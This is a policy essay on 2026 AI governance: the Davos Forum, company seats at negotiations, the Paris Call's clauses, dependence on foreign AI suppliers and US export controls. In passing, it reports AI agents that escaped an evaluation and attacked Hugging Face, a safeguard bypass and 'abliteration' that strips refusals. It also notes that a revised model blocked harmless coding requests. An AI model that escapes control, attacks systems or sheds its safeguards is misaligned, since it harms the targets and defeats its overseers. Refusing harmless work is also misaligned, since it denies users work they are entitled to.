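The best argument for the Forum is that it can influence attendees in ways that are rarely recorded. If 3,000 powerful people hear the head of a leading AI company ask for standards, a later proposal may meet less resistance without anyone crediting the panel. Kastner and colleagues report that several participants repeated developers' warnings that the worst risks may be closer than expected, which is some evidence that attendees took those warnings seriously.

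But the same message also reached governments through the New Delhi summit, the UN's scientific panel and the Security Council, and the Hugging Face breach was far more persuasive than any speech. Davos probably contributed a little, but nobody can measure how much.

### After January

Since then the Alliance has concentrated on how organisations adopt AI. It published seven reports in the first half of 2026. Two dealt with AI sovereignty, and most of the others were about how businesses and economies can use AI to transform themselves. The exception was a May playbook on adopting agents and deciding what to authorise them to do. Early in the year the Forum's staff still called one workstream "Safe Systems and Technologies", but it appears in the annual report as "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities".

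The Forum still works on security. It says its AI & Cybersecurity Initiative helps organisations manage the cyber risks of adopting AI. That is useful to a company deciding how much access to give an agent it has bought, but less so to a company like Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents it had neither bought nor authorised. The AGI council's short papers on control of AI systems and on international collaboration are closer to the questions negotiators face.

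The Forum also holds a summer meeting in China, which gives it an opportunity that some other groups lack. China is outside the network of government testing institutes, so a meeting there could introduce Chinese evaluators to foreign ones. More than 1,700 people were due to attend the June 2026 meeting in Dalian, and the agenda included unequal access to AI, privacy and security, according to Xinhua's *2026 Summer Davos highlights innovation, sustainability, cooperation* (2026). The technology session it describes was more commercial, covering personal AI agents, one-person companies and factory robots.

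The next Davos meeting is in January 2027. The Forum's annual report, published in September, describes continuing AI programmes but does not describe any safety text for participants to support at the meeting. Newsweek's *Global Food Systems Forum 2027*, an outside event, will take place alongside the meeting on 20 January and lists AI among the forces shaping the food economy.

Davos could do well at the modest job of getting AI companies to report incidents in the same way. Costa Rica wants progress on compatible incident reports by May. Chief executives can adopt one definition of an incident and one reporting form without anyone's permission. If the heads of the main AI companies agreed on these in January, governments would have four months to examine a form that developers were already using.

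## Companies at the negotiating table

In November 2026, nine AI companies and nine governments signed an international declaration on AI safety. Companies usually lobby over the rules for their industry and leave states to sign the agreements, but AI executives have begun to sit with heads of government while the rules are still under discussion.

Companies that help to write the rules they will have to follow have an obvious conflict of interest. But it is hard to see how anyone could write good rules for frontier models without the people who build them, so the useful question is when companies may legitimately take part.

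### Three tests of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred a different one. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, the consent of the governed and good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third, fair procedure.

A rule meets the test of consent if the people who will bear its burdens and risks have agreed to it, directly or through a government that answers to them. The procedure is fair if those people can learn what is being proposed and have a real chance to change it, and if nobody judges their own case. To meet the test of results, the rule has to prevent more harm than would have been prevented without it.

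In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and regulators from about a dozen rich countries, set standards for how much capital banks must hold. More than 100 countries eventually adopted them, mostly because they found them useful, although few of those countries had a seat on the committee. The UN's Global Dialogue, by contrast, gives every state a seat but has no power to decide anything.

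When a company such as OpenAI signs an agreement, it can accept duties and the burdens they place on it, but it can't consent on behalf of the people its models might harm.

### What companies bring

Companies have information that negotiators need. OpenAI knew that its models were reaching the open internet about seven weeks before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Only developers know what their unreleased models can do, and without that knowledge officials may draft rules that are easy to evade or needlessly expensive.

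AI companies control the systems. A government can order a company to halt a training run, but the company's engineers have to do it. Companies can also act before a law exists. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature, whereas a company can change its own testing procedure in a week.

Industries have sometimes regulated themselves well. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that the institute had made the plants safer. Every operator knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry, and a federal regulator with the power to shut plants backed the institute.

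The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which American manufacturers adopted after the Bhopal disaster, asked members to improve their environmental and safety practices. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no real penalty for members that did nothing.

AI companies have the same motive as nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company would lead to regulation of them all. But outside the EU they mostly lack a regulator that could shut anything down, so they currently resemble the chemical industry more closely.

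### What their presence costs

A company that takes part in negotiations can steer discussion towards subjects that suit it, such as investment and skills, and away from limits on its products. It also has reason to prefer vague duties.

Suppose a company sees a 50% chance of a law that would cost it 100, and believes that signing a voluntary pledge would lower the chance to 30%. Signing is worth 20 to the company, even if the pledge prevents no harm. If a precise pledge costs 15 to keep, a vague one costs 2, and either would lower the chance equally, the company will choose the vague one. But if governments made clear that only the precise pledge would delay the law, the company would still gain by signing it. Governments that accept vague pledges are therefore probably asking for too little.

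Some evidence suggests that the threat of a law changes how companies behave. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members of environmental groups, where stricter rules were more likely.

Companies can also crowd out other participants. There are more than 2,000 AI governance initiatives worldwide, which makes taking part expensive. A large developer can send specialists to every meeting that matters to it, while a small country's ministry or a charity has to choose a few.

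Governments have shut the tobacco industry out of health policymaking. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires its members to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Governments could do this because the evidence on smoking was in public journals and they needed little from cigarette makers. Much of the evidence on frontier AI is inside the companies, so excluding them completely would leave the people writing the rules without evidence they need.

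### The quarrel over multistakeholder governance

Multistakeholder governance involves companies, civil society and experts alongside governments. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, sets out the case against it in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). No accepted rule determines who counts as a stakeholder or how many seats each group should get, so whoever convenes the meeting decides both and can leave out likely objectors. Governments also have legal duties to their citizens, while an executive's main duty is to the company.

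Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis are less hostile. They argued in 2015 that the label "multistakeholder" covers arrangements that distribute power very differently. The label therefore doesn't show who makes a forum's decisions, and a mix of participants isn't good in itself.

MSI Integrity, a research group that began at Harvard Law School, spent a decade studying 40 initiatives that set human rights standards for companies. It concluded in 2020 that such initiatives were useful for building trust and dialogue but could not be relied on to hold companies to account. Its conclusion is a reason to doubt that a similar body could police AI developers.

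Defenders of company involvement point to the internet, whose technical standards engineers from companies, universities and elsewhere have written together since the 1980s. That effort succeeded, but it was an easier case because everybody gains when computers can exchange data, whereas a company may lose its best product to a safety limit.

They also reply, more persuasively, that talks between states leave people out too, and that some governments don't answer to their citizens. States negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty, with companies, civil society and academics attending as observers. In January 2023 Euractiv reported that negotiators had moved the drafting into a closed group at the request of the United States, so the observers could not follow it. Even with companies kept out of the drafting, the finished treaty set no strict duties for them and let each state decide how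 far to bind the private sector.

In June 2019 the UN and the World Economic Forum signed a partnership covering six subjects, including climate change, health and digital cooperation, to speed up work on the UN's development goals for 2030. Hundreds of civil-society groups signed an open letter asking Secretary-General António Guterres to end it. They called the agreement corporate capture and feared that it would give large companies privileged access to the UN and weaken the role of governments.

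Guterres had presented the agreement as a way to enlist the private sector in goals that governments could not reach alone, and the UN did lack the money to meet them. The agreement gave the Forum no vote in any UN body, so "capture" was an exaggeration.

The critics had a better case on procedure. The General Assembly never voted on the partnership, and the Forum's paying partners already had easier access to officials than most people do. The results have not proved the UN right either. In 2025 the UN reported that fewer than a fifth of the goals' targets were on track, though a pandemic and several wars contributed far more to that than any partnership did.

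### Lunch in Évian

For the G7 summit in Évian on 15–17 June 2026, France invited the heads or senior staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, along with several start-ups, to a working lunch with the leaders. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented.

The summit does fairly well on consent among its members, because voters can remove the leaders who signed its declarations. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. The rest of the world had no say, which matters more for frontier AI than for something like a G7 tax agreement.

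The weak point was the procedure. The host chose the companies, and because the lunch was private, outsiders could not find out who asked for what. A consumer group that suspected a company of talking the leaders out of a rule had no way to check.

The leaders adopted nine declarations, and the clearest commitments on AI concerned children. The leaders committed to chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and to coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also discussed sharing information about incidents. None of this limits what a developer may build. But governments wrote the declarations, so the lunch was closer to a normal industry consultation than to joint rule-making.

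Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, took a middle position in a Brookings article after the summit, arguing that the G7 should accept the AI standards offer but make it enforceable.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

A second body, the AI for Good Global Commission, gives executives permanent seats. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, launched it on 2 July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Qualcomm.

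The Commission is more representative than Évian. Its members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Togo, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Singapore, whose governments rarely get to question the head of Nvidia. These leaders joined voluntarily, but nobody elected the Commission to speak for the countries outside it.

A software executive helped to launch the Commission, and civil society is not one of the three groups that Tanner and colleagues name in describing its membership. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the Commission made its priority the digital divide facing the 2.2 billion people still offline. This is a good cause, but it is also a market for companies that sell chips and cloud computing, and a much more comfortable subject for them than whether to delay a model.

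It is too early to judge the Commission's results. It follows the model of the Broadband Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 2010 to publish reports and non-binding targets. One target was for basic broadband to cost less than 2% of average monthly income by 2025. Public targets like this can embarrass governments and companies into doing more. They are poorly suited to frontier safety, where a single company missing the target might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

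### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, went further than either because companies themselves signed up to duties. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and about 50 people took part in Paris or by video. Macron chose the guests, as the host had in Évian. He invited practitioners, researchers and industrialists, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

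Early reports give six states and ten companies, as does the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list published by the Government of the Netherlands on 10 November has nine of each:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

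The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, with no reason given. The Canadian list also includes four civil-society signatories: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. Of the six larger companies at the Évian lunch, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral accepted the call's soft commitments by signing in Paris.

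Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft from the United States, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Domyn from Italy were among the companies that signed although their home governments did not. An advantage of letting companies sign is that a developer can accept a duty its government won't impose, but the government best placed to enforce that duty has then not agreed to it.

Few states have consented. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, including China and India, behind the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit. The new list is shorter, and Sierra Leone is the only African state on it, but this smaller group agreed on a more specific text.

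### The three commitments, clause by clause

The Call has three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and warning. The table sets each clause beside the wording that weakens it.

| Commitment | Clause | What softens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline, and nobody in charge |
| 1. Evaluation | Publication of test findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could" include stress tests |
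| 2. Responsibility | "Strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life | Only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
| 2. Responsibility | Clear liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | Governments "recognize the need" for it |
| 2. Responsibility | Disclosure of a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | No required level of detail |
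| 2. Responsibility | Developers' support for independent evaluation | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices" |
| 2. Responsibility | Means of shutting models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| 2. Responsibility | Action on the removal of safeguards from models | Developers "acknowledge the risk" and the importance of addressing it |
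| 2. Responsibility | Internal monitoring, testing and protection for researchers | Developers "recognize the importance" of these and are "working on" a governance structure |
| 3. Warning | Timely sharing of information on serious incidents and early signs of harm | Signatories "recognize the value" of it |
| 3. Warning | A new mechanism for cooperation | Signatories see value in "exploring whether" it would help |
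| 3. Warning | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, without fear of retaliation | Concerns must be about systemic risks and rest on "reasonable grounds" |

The clause on independent evaluation is the weakest of the clauses that begin with a promise. The developer decides what is appropriate, and a company that has never allowed outside testing could claim that refusing it is consistent with its existing practice. Some room for judgement is reasonable, because a small image model doesn't need as much scrutiny as a model that can hack. But the clause could have named the dangerous abilities for which outside testing is always appropriate.

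The force of "strict compliance", the toughest-sounding phrase in the document, depends on where a company is. The EU has a law to comply with, but in the United States the June executive order on frontier models is voluntary, so an American signatory has few national standards to follow.

The shutdown clause is better because it covers training and internal use, which the Council of Europe's treaty mostly leaves out and the EU's research exemption may also leave out. Its main gap is that it requires a switch but sets no rule for when to use it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, and a better switch would not have changed that decision. The clause is also limited to operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded or stolen copies of a model, though no developer could honestly promise to shut those down.

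The text mentions "abliteration" as a way of removing safeguards, which means editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Anyone with a downloaded copy of a model can attempt this. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, which may be why the clause also includes praise for the benefits of open-weight development.

The third commitment has the right scope but is weakly worded. It covers early signs of serious harm as well as harm itself, so it would have covered OpenAI's first escape in May. But it doesn't require anyone to report anything by any date. The promise of channels for whistleblowers is firmer, and governments are responsible for keeping it. It is also easy to check, since each of the nine either sets up a channel or doesn't.

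Some participants did not sign the text, and those who did promised independent evaluation only where appropriate. But in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron said he had obtained commitments "from everyone" to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

The official versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée's version and the Dutch text list it among the areas where participants agreed that results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. This makes little practical difference, because none of the commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

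### No common limit on risk

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, responded that the Call is too weak. According to Stanciuc's report of this criticism, the text sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could get the same test score and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments.

The group had made a similar complaint about Europe's own law. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers assess themselves against levels of acceptable risk they set themselves. Its article on the New Delhi summit, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, argues that voluntary principles end up abandoned, bypassed or ignored, and calls for common red lines with an international agency to check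 compliance.

The Call describes itself as laying foundations, and its promised common framework is meant to cover risk management as well as testing, so the signatories could add limits later. They could also fairly argue that common measurement has to come first. Some of the nine companies might have stayed out if the signatories had insisted on a limit in November.

This would be more convincing if risk limits were a new subject. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to hold back models that exceeded the companies' own risk limits. The Paris Call neither repeats that promise nor replaces the companies' separate limits with a common one. It makes progress on shutdown and early warning, but governments have let two and a half years go by without progress on limits.

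French voters might have backed a tougher text. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay poll in which 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it temporarily, and only 8% wanted to speed it up. Asked what should guide AI, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. CeSIA commissioned the poll, and it is easy to favour ethics when the question includes no drawbacks. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the need for the companies' consent limited the text more than the need for the public's.

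### Letting companies advise

The EU followed a better procedure for its code of practice for AI models. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and they published successive drafts and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society. Companies still had plenty of influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access, including their own workshops. But outsiders could compare drafts, see which duties had weakened and object before the text was final.

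The code also rests on a law that elected governments and a parliament had passed, so companies that decline to sign it still have to meet the underlying duties. Meta declined and Google signed, although Google later stayed out of the Paris Call. Europe's rules apply to both.

The signatories in Paris could borrow most of this for the common framework they have promised. Independent experts would write it, perhaps from the network of government testing institutes that the Call already mentions. They would publish drafts together with each company's proposed changes, so everyone could see which company had asked for the words "where appropriate". Companies would still supply the technical knowledge that nobody else has. Governments would pay for specialists from poorer countries to take part, and would make the final decision on any limit.

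## When the spread of AI creates dependence

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models, so most of the governments negotiating over AI safety import the technology they want to make safe. Diffusion, the spread of AI systems and the ability to use them across countries and sectors, lets a clinic or a tax office work with models that nobody nearby could build. It can also give someone abroad the power to cut off access to those models, as the US government did to every foreign user of two models in June 2026.

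### What counts as dependence

A user depends on a supplier when the supplier can withdraw or change a service that the user cannot replace in time at a bearable cost. Buying from abroad does not by itself create dependence. For an office that uses a foreign model to polish its emails, this is ordinary trade, because the office could switch to a rival the same afternoon or, if there were no rival, its staff could write their own emails. A hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around the same model, and would need three months to test another, depends on it, even if it pays the same price.

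A supplier can also harm users without withdrawing its service. It can raise the price, retire the version they have tested, or alter what the model refuses to do, and users with no alternative have to accept these changes.

When two sides depend on each other, either could seriously hurt the other by cutting off what it provides. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that no country can develop AI entirely alone, not even the United States or China. The supply of advanced chips supports this argument. According to the United Nations scientific panel, single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for making the chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them.

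ASML's chipmaking machines give the Dutch some leverage over Washington, but it works slowly. If ASML stopped exporting, chip factories would carry on with the machines they already had, perhaps for years. An American order can shut off a model in an evening. Two countries can therefore depend on each other and still have very unequal leverage in a dispute that lasts a month.

Lack of access is a different problem from dependence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Everyone else missed out on a better tool, but their work didn't stop, because they hadn't started using it. Similarly, a ministry without AI has nothing to lose in a cut-off. If a foreign company gives it free access and it reorganises its work around the technology, the ministry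 gains access but becomes dependent on the company.

### Four tests, layer by layer

Four questions help show how dependent a user is: whether the supplier can cut the user off, how soon the user could switch, what switching would cost, and what would still work in the meantime. The answers have to be considered together. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for two days but needs five days to switch has a three-day gap that endangers patients.

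An AI service also has several layers, often from different suppliers, and the answers differ from layer to layer. The times below are rough and vary a good deal between users.

| Layer | Can a supplier cut the user off? | Time to switch | Main cost | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can stop new deliveries | Years, for the most advanced | Slower or dearer chips | Chips already installed |
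| Data centres | It can close a rented account at once | Weeks or months | Moving software and data | Whatever runs on the user's own machines |
| Models | Closed ones, within hours; not an open-weight copy the user already has | Hours to months | Testing and adapting a replacement | Other suppliers' models and downloaded copies |
| Data | It can lock data that it stores | Days with a spare copy, perhaps never without one | Copying and converting | Whatever the user has copied |
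| Skills | It can recall its own engineers, but not the user's staff | Years | Training and salaries | Work that people can still do themselves |

A chip embargo puts pressure on a country slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on public data about more than 500 systems, finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, a country with just enough chips for a leading training run today would, after two years without deliveries, have about 6% of the compute needed for one. It could keep running its existing services but would have no realistic chance of building the next generation of models.

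The three largest cloud companies reportedly hold over 60% of the world cloud market. The UN panel considers computing power within a country's own borders increasingly necessary for its autonomy. A local data centre only partly provides that autonomy, because a foreign company may own it and foreign export rules may still apply to its chips.

A user of a closed model has no control over it. With an open-weight model, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer can't revoke access, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Paris Call recommends that developers have the means to shut down their models, but this also gives them power over the people who rely on those models. No choice of model therefore fully satisfies both safety and independence. Even a downloaded model leaves its user dependent if it runs on a rented server abroad, because the server's owner can stop it.

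**Data.** Courts on the user's own side can also interrupt a service. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and distrust of US technology companies spread through Europe. Kerry recalls that the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. A European company could therefore lose the legal basis for using an American service even if the supplier is willing to keep providing it. Data also limits the choice of replacements. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel reports that AI development covers only a small fraction of them. If only one supplier's model works well in a user's language, that user has no good replacement for it.

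**Skills** affect the other layers, because a user without people who can test a new model will take much longer to switch. The panel finds that even in advanced economies most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. Skills also determine what still works during a cut-off. For example, a company that has let all its translators go can't return to human translation when it loses access to AI for a fortnight.

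### What the 75% figure measures

People often measure dependence by the UN panel's breakdown of computing power: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. After the June cut-off, the German economist Clemens Fuest used similar numbers to warn that Europe is vulnerable because it has less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

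However, the panel counted machines by where they are, not by who controls them. A supercomputer in Finland counts as European even if an American company owns it or rents all of it. The panel also covered only the 500 largest clusters known in 2025, so its figures leave out secret military systems, clusters that companies haven't disclosed, and smaller clusters, which may be enough to run a model for a hospital or a ministry. The figures also don't distinguish between training new models and running existing ones, and a user who has been cut off mainly needs to run them.

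A country with few supercomputers could still do well on the four tests if it had several suppliers under different governments. In practice the choice is narrow. Institutions in the United States and China produced 88% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States produced 59, China 35, and the rest of the world 13.

Concentrating AI suppliers in one country does the most harm when a single government can stop them all. Two unrelated suppliers that each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year would both fail in the same year only about once in 400 years. If both answer to a government that might stop them together, the odds could be closer to one in 20 each year. Splitting work between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore protects a foreign user if one of the companies goes bankrupt, but much less if the US government orders both to stop serving foreign users.

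### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and could face civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

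According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The research firm Gartner called the order the first case of a government blocking an AI model that customers were already using.

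The letter gave no specific reason but cited laws that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. The government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

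The US government had a serious case for acting fast. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A hostile intelligence agency with access to such a model for a week could do damage that no later ban would undo. But the letter treated a hospital in an allied country the same way as a hostile intelligence agency. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the letter also shut out foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders, whose help the United States might need in a shared crisis.

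On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the revised model blocked harmless coding requests more often.

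Foreign governments were alarmed. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. At the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron warned that France would not buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access to American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected allies too.

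Americans complained as well. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their best tools. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Such letters matter for dependence because foreign users can't study them and prepare, as they could with published rules.

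The critics who spoke of a "kill switch" were right on the first of the four tests, since a government with which the users had no contract cut them off within hours. On the other tests, most users were not badly affected. They could switch to Anthropic's older models or to its competitors the same evening, and few could have built anything important on a product that had been public for three days. The main exception was cyber defence, where Mythos 5 had no equal. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The small losses in June are a poor guide to the next case, because an identical order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would do far more damage.

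The episode gave other countries a strong motive to look for alternatives but did not create any alternatives. Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 national AI projects in 2026, by a count Kerry cites. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate.

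### Renting chips from a third country

In November the United States extended its control to the use of chips that had already left the country. It had long banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres elsewhere. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that this let China "access our tech through the cloud" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

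The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Those that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

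The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to around 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of the amount at which the EU's AI Act singles out a model. The limit is therefore low enough to affect training well below the frontier. Separate data centres could each stay under it, but the rule adds together sites that operators have linked to work as one, and a large training run spread across sites would need those links.

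The bureau says it is concerned about security because rented chips could be used to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It exempts recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for each customer, because it does not see the same threat in them. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep renting chips to run its recommendations.

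Under the rule, a data centre in Malaysia can own its hardware and still have little control over it. The bureau's leverage is over future deliveries, so the centre's existing chips would keep running after a refusal, but the business would slowly fall behind. The owner must choose between its Chinese customers and its American supplier, and has no comparable supplier to switch to. The bureau also puts pressure on governments by warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

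The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Brazil can import without one. Whatever its effect on security, the rule will probably make Brazil more reliant on American cloud companies.

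### What a backup is worth

Suppose a company loses $2 million for every day without its AI service, and there is a 5% chance each year of a cut-off lasting 18 days, as in June. Its expected loss is:

0.05 × 18 × $2 million = $1.8 million a year

A risk-neutral user, who cares only about average losses, should pay no more than this for a backup that starts at once and does everything the original did. A backup that took three days to start would prevent only 15 days of losses, so the user should pay at most $1.5 million for it. If the company could already switch to another supplier in three days, even a perfect backup would add only $300,000 of protection a year.

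The result depends heavily on two guesses, the chance of a cut-off and its length. With only one clear case so far, nobody can say whether 5% is right. A full backup costing $5 million a year would be justified only if the chance were at least about 14%. The length is just as uncertain, since Anthropic's customers were told "until further notice" and could not know that they would wait less than three weeks. If one cut-off in ten lasted a year instead of 18 days, the expected loss would nearly triple, to about $5.3 million.

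Few users are risk-neutral either. An 18-day cut-off would cost this company $36 million, which would bankrupt it if it had only $20 million in reserve. It could sensibly pay more than $1.8 million, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. A hospital also has to consider the deaths a cut-off could cause. A backup that many users share may fail when they all need it on the same day.

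The calculation leaves out political pressure. A government that faces a $36 million loss, and believes the threat, has reason to give up anything worth less than that, such as a tax on foreign technology companies. If it gives in, the cut-off never happens and the formula shows no loss. The same threat can then work again the following year. A backup would help the government resist the threat even if nobody ever switched it on, so $1.8 million may be far too low a limit on what a government spends on one.

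In June Washington obtained its commitments from Anthropic, not from allied governments. But at the Évian summit Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States could then grant or remove this access at will, and that allies would compete for a place on the list of partners. A government on that list would have a reason to avoid annoying Washington even without a threat of removal.

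## Ways to share AI without creating dependence

A government willing to pay for a backup could download a model, share a computing centre with its neighbours, build its own model, buy from several suppliers, bargain for guarantees or train more of its people. Each option helps with some layers of an AI service and does little for the others. The United States and China also offer packages that combine several of these options.

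### Downloading an open-weight model

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can run it without an internet connection, adapt it to local needs and keep it for as long as it has working hardware.

The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on how much memory the model takes up. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, which leaves too little room for the text being processed, so in practice the model needs two chips. At one byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, it fits on one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they nearly fill five of these chips, so users typically run the model on a server with eight.

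A hospital group can afford to run its own copy of a downloadable model, and nobody abroad can switch that copy off. But the producer can still withhold the next version. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the licence gave no rights to companies based in the European Union. Those companies could keep using Llama 3.1, which they already had.

How much a downloaded model's age matters depends on the task. A two-year-old model that translates discharge letters well will continue to do so, but one that defends a network against new attacks will soon be inadequate. Downloading a model removes dependence on its supplier, but not any dependence on others for the chips and engineers the user also needs.

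### Sharing a computing centre

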